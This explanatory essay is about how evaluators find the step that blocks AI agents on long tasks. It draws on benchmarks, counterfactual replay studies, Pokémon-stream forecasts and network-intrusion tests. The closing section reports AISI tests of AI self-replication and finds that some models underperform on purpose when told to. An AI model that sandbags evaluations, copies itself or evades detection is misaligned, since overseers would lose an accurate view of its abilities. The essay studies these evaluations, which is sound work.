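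The test conditions also matter. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. That extra access may have gotten the agents past a step that would otherwise have held them up. Without defenders, a clumsy move only delays an agent, as a lost battle does in Pokémon. On a real network with defenders, avoiding detection could be the hardest step, and this test didn't measure it.

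Another evaluator found a more gradual change between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on a set of complete attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Institute's figures describe one network, while Irregular's average covers several scenarios. The average would have risen by about as much if about a third of the scenarios had gone from never succeeding to always succeeding and the rest had stayed the same.

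## Attempts to name the blocking step in advance

Someone who watches an agent fail may know which step blocks it now, what it would do after that step, or when a later model will get past it, but knowing one of these doesn't mean knowing the others. When Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck connecting to the robot dog, for instance, observers couldn't tell from that failure how it would do on the later tasks or how soon a newer model would connect.

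Evaluators have four main ways to look for a blocking step before any attempt has got past it. They can test each step alone, supply the result of the suspected step and see whether the agent finishes, look for steps where repeated attempts differ, or sort past errors by the skill they involve. Each method can miss a blocking step that another would find.

### Testing each step alone

A table of the agent's success rates on individual steps would show the weakest one if it included every step and the agent did as well on a step alone as in the middle of the task. Neither condition held for Checkers Jumping. A person listing its steps would probably leave out copying out the row of pieces, and GPT-5.2 did better on a hard move when it had just made the moves before it.

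Testing a step once is also not enough. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A trial set of 500 questions had shown that broad categories mix several skills, so the Google researchers wrote each new seed question to need a single narrow skill, and a wrong answer points to that skill. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant.

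Random lapses or particular variants that a model fails every time could explain the drop. Only such variants would block a task outright. You can't distinguish these explanations by trying each step once, and repeating the tests won't reveal a variant they don't include.

### How an early gate hides later ones

Suppose a task has ten steps in a fixed order, and an agent gets each of eight steps right 99% of the time. It can never do step 3, and it does step 7 only 20% of the time. In a hundred runs, about two fail at the first two steps and 98 stop at step 3, so nobody sees the agent attempt step 7. A second agent that also can't do step 3, but gets step 7 right 99% of the time, would produce the same record. If the next versions of both agents get step 3 right 99% of the time, the first will finish 18% of its runs and the second 90%.

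If the two hard steps are swapped, so that the agent does step 3 20% of the time and can never do step 7, about 78 runs in 100 fail at step 3, and 19 reach step 7 and fail there. The agent still never finishes the task, but the evaluator can see both obstacles. Dividing each step's failures by the number of runs that reached it gives a failure rate of 80% for step 3 and 100% for step 7. The raw counts make step 3 look like the bigger problem because it has four times as many failures.

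### Supplying the missing result

If a person does step 3 for the agent and then hands back control, the evaluator sees how the agent does on the rest. In the example, one agent would finish the task in about two of ten such runs and the other in about nine, which is nearly always enough to tell them apart.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a version of this in which a second model supplies the correction. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock, and collected 62 failed runs by small models, keeping only failures that the same agent tended to repeat. The second model read a whole run, picked one step and proposed a different action for it. A program then restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue alone, five times. As a control,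 it also restored the same state and repeated the agent's original action.

As a placebo, the program restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, and 28% of these continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, an evaluator would have credited many lucky restarts to the diagnosis. The best diagnosing model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate 51 points above the placebo, although the gaps between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. Using the best correction that any model proposed for each run would have brought success to 72%. In 5 of the 62 failures, no model repaired the run.

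In most of these runs, changing one action was enough, and the agent could do the steps that followed. This is good evidence for single blocking mistakes, but it has two limits. Canale and Soulis excluded runs in which the agent ran out of steps, and they tested small agents on tasks that somewhat better models already do well.

In one run, a correction at either of two steps could rescue the task, which makes it hard to name a single blocking step. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed because its email to him was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models rewrote that email, the second-to-last action of the run, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five continuations. Three models went back nine steps and had the agent look up an order. This worked in one to three of five continuations, while the placebo at that step never worked.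 The last model changed the amount of a refund, and all five continuations failed, although three succeeded with the placebo at that step.

Agreement about the step did not guarantee a good repair either. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step on 87% of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

Few researchers test the cause of a failure by changing a step and rerunning the task, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). More often, they have a language model read the log and name a cause. One such study listed poor checking of results among the ways agents fail, but it also often found poor checking in successful runs, so poor checking alone can't explain the failures. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead replaces a step, reruns the rest, and looks for the smallest change that makes the task succeed.

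Supplying a result requires somebody to know the right one, so the method can't be used on steps that nobody can do yet. It can also mislead when an agent needs the missing skill more than once. If Hershey had shown Claude Opus 4.6 where to push the first boulder in Victory Road, it would have walked on to the next boulder and got stuck there. The agent would then have looked further from finishing than it was, because a single new skill could have let it solve all four puzzles.

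Canale and Soulis also tried to collect new failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. It passed 92% of the late-delivery tasks on the first attempt. Only three of its failures in 210 attempts were repeatable, and even those usually disappeared when the program restarted the run. A weaker agent had produced 21 lasting failures on 20 of the same 70 tasks. In this kind of work, at least, the stronger agent does not seem to have met new obstacles of the same kind after getting past the old ones.

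### Where repeated attempts disagree

Looking for disagreement among a model's repeated answers requires the least knowledge, because the evaluator needs neither the right answer nor a person to supply it. This method flagged many of the hard steps in Checkers Jumping, but it was least likely to flag steps where a model made the same mistake every time.

It is unclear how common such steps are outside puzzles. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models made three attempts at each of 2,876 questions, and all 24 attempts failed on 461 of them (16%). If each attempt had even a 12% chance of success, all 24 would fail only about one time in twenty, so most of these 461 questions were probably close to impossible for the models. Some may have faulty reference answers, as with the software chains that no model passed. Attempts can also fail in different ways, and an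 evaluator would then still see them disagree.

Asking a second model helps less than the puzzles suggested. In Checkers Jumping, each model had its own hard moves, but models tended to fail together on the intuitive judgments about pictures in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026). On questions that five or more models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

### Sorting errors by skill

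If most of an agent's errors involve one skill, evaluators can expect trouble at any step that needs it, including steps that no run has reached. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in their test, and that extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. A longer time limit is therefore unlikely to get an agent past a blocking step that depends on vision. A better model or a tool, such as the maps Gemini had when it played Pokémon, is more likely to help.

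The 73% depends on the choice of questions. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong within four tries in May or June 2026 and the failure would seem absurd to people. A set of office tasks would produce a different mix of failures. Of the 8,573 failures sorted in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a lower share, 53%, were failures of perception. Another 41% were failures to infer what a picture implied but did not show, and 5% were failures of abstract reasoning.

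Sorting failures by their first error can hide later errors, as an early gate does. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested three leading models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots, and assigned each of 380 failed attempts one cause, based on the first decisive error. The most common cause, in 152 attempts, was misjudged depth. For instance, when asked to rank glasses by how much water they held, a model put the nearest first because it looked largest. If a model misread a picture and would then have reasoned badly about it, only the misreading counted. Correcting the misjudged depth might therefore turn some of the 152 failures into successes and others into reasoning failures.

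In another 39 attempts, the model read the scene correctly but checked the wrong thing. When asked what a rabbit could hide behind, it chose large objects without checking the space behind them. This looks like a vision error if you see only the answer. Most viewers of the Pokémon stream also blamed vision for the trouble with the floor switches in Victory Road, though one blamed judgment. The distinction matters because a zoom tool helps only if the problem is vision.

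Evaluators cannot assume that a better model is better at every skill. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities that *HumanSightBench* covers and tied for first in three more, but it did worse than Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving color. An overall score can rise without any improvement in the skill that blocks a task.

### What people predicted about Pokémon

Guesses about the Pokémon stream are unusually well documented. About a month after it began in 2025, Hershey told Engadget that Claude might need only a "small, tiny set of skills" to beat the game. He also said the next model might instead improve in ways he didn't yet understand and teach him many smaller lessons. It took seven more models and over a year for Claude to win, and several skills improved gradually, which fits the second possibility better.

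The same article named poor vision as one of the main reasons Claude struggled. That diagnosis was good, but it didn't show the order in which obstacles would appear or how long each would last. Viewers who tried to predict later obstacles singled out the Safari Zone, but Claude Opus 4.5 had far more trouble with the mansion that came after it. Even descriptions of the current model became outdated quickly. Two months after one viewer's detailed account of Opus 4.5, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* listed conclusions in it that no longer held.

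The most accurate prediction came near the end, in early 2026, when viewers identified the switches in Victory Road as the blocking step about three months before Opus 4.7 got past them. Viewers disagreed about the skill involved, but they knew that only the last battles remained after the switches, because anybody can look up the rest of the game.

Forecasts of the date improved at about the same time. In an early snapshot of *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast was July 13, 2025, with a 4.9% chance that the win would come after the end of the year. By a later snapshot, the estimate had moved past December 31. One participant thought they had partly caused the early optimism by continuing to post encouraging updates on Claude's progress. The same participant recalled that from February 2026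 on, most forecasters had expected a win in May or June, and Claude won in May.

The forecasters may have done better because by February they knew which obstacle remained, or because the stream had made them more cautious. They may also have been lucky. The two 2025 snapshots include only five and eight forecasters, and they cover a single game.

### Predictions about other work

For most jobs, nobody can look up what comes after the blocking step. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, chose ten tasks and predicted whether AI would be able to do them by the end of the year, giving half of them about an 80% chance and half about a 20% chance. In August she scored the predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and found that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Two of the tasks show how hard it is to foresee the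 last step.

Cotra had given a 20% chance that an AI agent would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. She was thinking mostly about whether agents could do the mathematics. By August, they had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. But several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Explanation, which she had hardly considered, may have replaced the mathematics as the blocking step.

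The other was organizing a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, including the invitations, replies, food and cake. Cotra had given this an 80% chance. She wrote that "it feels like every component is there", yet she knew of no agent that had done the whole job. Two AI models helped her score the list. One answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other that it hadn't. She leaned toward the second but called the result unclear, since setting up an agent might take more effort and money than anyone wants to spend on a party. If so, what's missing is a motive rather than a skill, and none of the four methods would detect that. She doesn't think this explains why no agent has planned a wedding, because people would pay for that. She expects the obstacle there to be poor reliability and judgment.

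In a December 2025 essay in One Useful Thing, Mollick advised readers to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks, and suggested that memory, real-time learning and acting in the physical world might be solved next. He gave no dates or tests for these, so it is hard to judge how accurate the list is. At least some progress is visible on each.

AI has improved at physical tasks in stages that outsiders could follow. General-purpose models at first failed to connect to a robot. They later beat specialized robot models at handling objects, although they still misread many household scenes.

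Cotra considers games a good test of real-time learning because an agent has to improve over hours of play. Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. By her rough estimate, it used far less computation than a ten-year-old's brain would need to learn the game, but Fable had already learned a lot about Pokémon in training. Cotra's harder test uses Slay the Spire 2, a card game with less written about it than its predecessor, and requires an agent to match the win rate of a top player with 50 hours of practice. The best results she found in August came from agents with a harness built for Slay the Spire. They won six of ten games at the basic difficulty and none of 21 games two levels up.

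The memory problem Mollick described is that models do not permanently learn from the work they do. Harnesses partly work around this by letting a model keep notes, but how useful the notes are depends on how well the model chooses what to write down and what to delete.

Mollick also pointed out that once AI gains a missing ability, the next obstacle may not be a lack of ability. If AI found promising drugs ten times as fast, clinical trials would still need patients, and regulators would still need to review the results. Testing a model would not reveal these obstacles, but anyone who works in drug development could name them.

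### Self-replication as a test case

Evaluators have strong reasons to want all three kinds of knowledge about dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers and keep running there, using simplified tasks that each cover one part of the process. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 tasks from a set of 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

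That average combines uneven results. The five best models did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at the later ones, copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access to them. Because the Institute tested each stage separately, the weak later results were visible despite the strong early ones, and a model could be tested on a later stage without having to reach it by itself.

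The tests don't measure how the parts would combine, and a real attempt would need several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. In AISI's summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Institute cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in the real world. It also acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. A model might even fail on purpose, which would make a step look like the blocking one when it isn't. The Institute found that some models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of a model planning to underperform unprompted and found none, though its methods could miss a model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning.

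The Institute presented these results as a snapshot and explicitly not as a forecast. A year later, two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network. That test measured intrusion rather than self-replication, but breaking into machines and keeping access to them is similar enough to the later stages of self-replication that the 2025 list of weak areas is probably out of date. The Institute had correctly identified the weak stages for the models of the time, but it could not have predicted from the scores how long they would stay weak.
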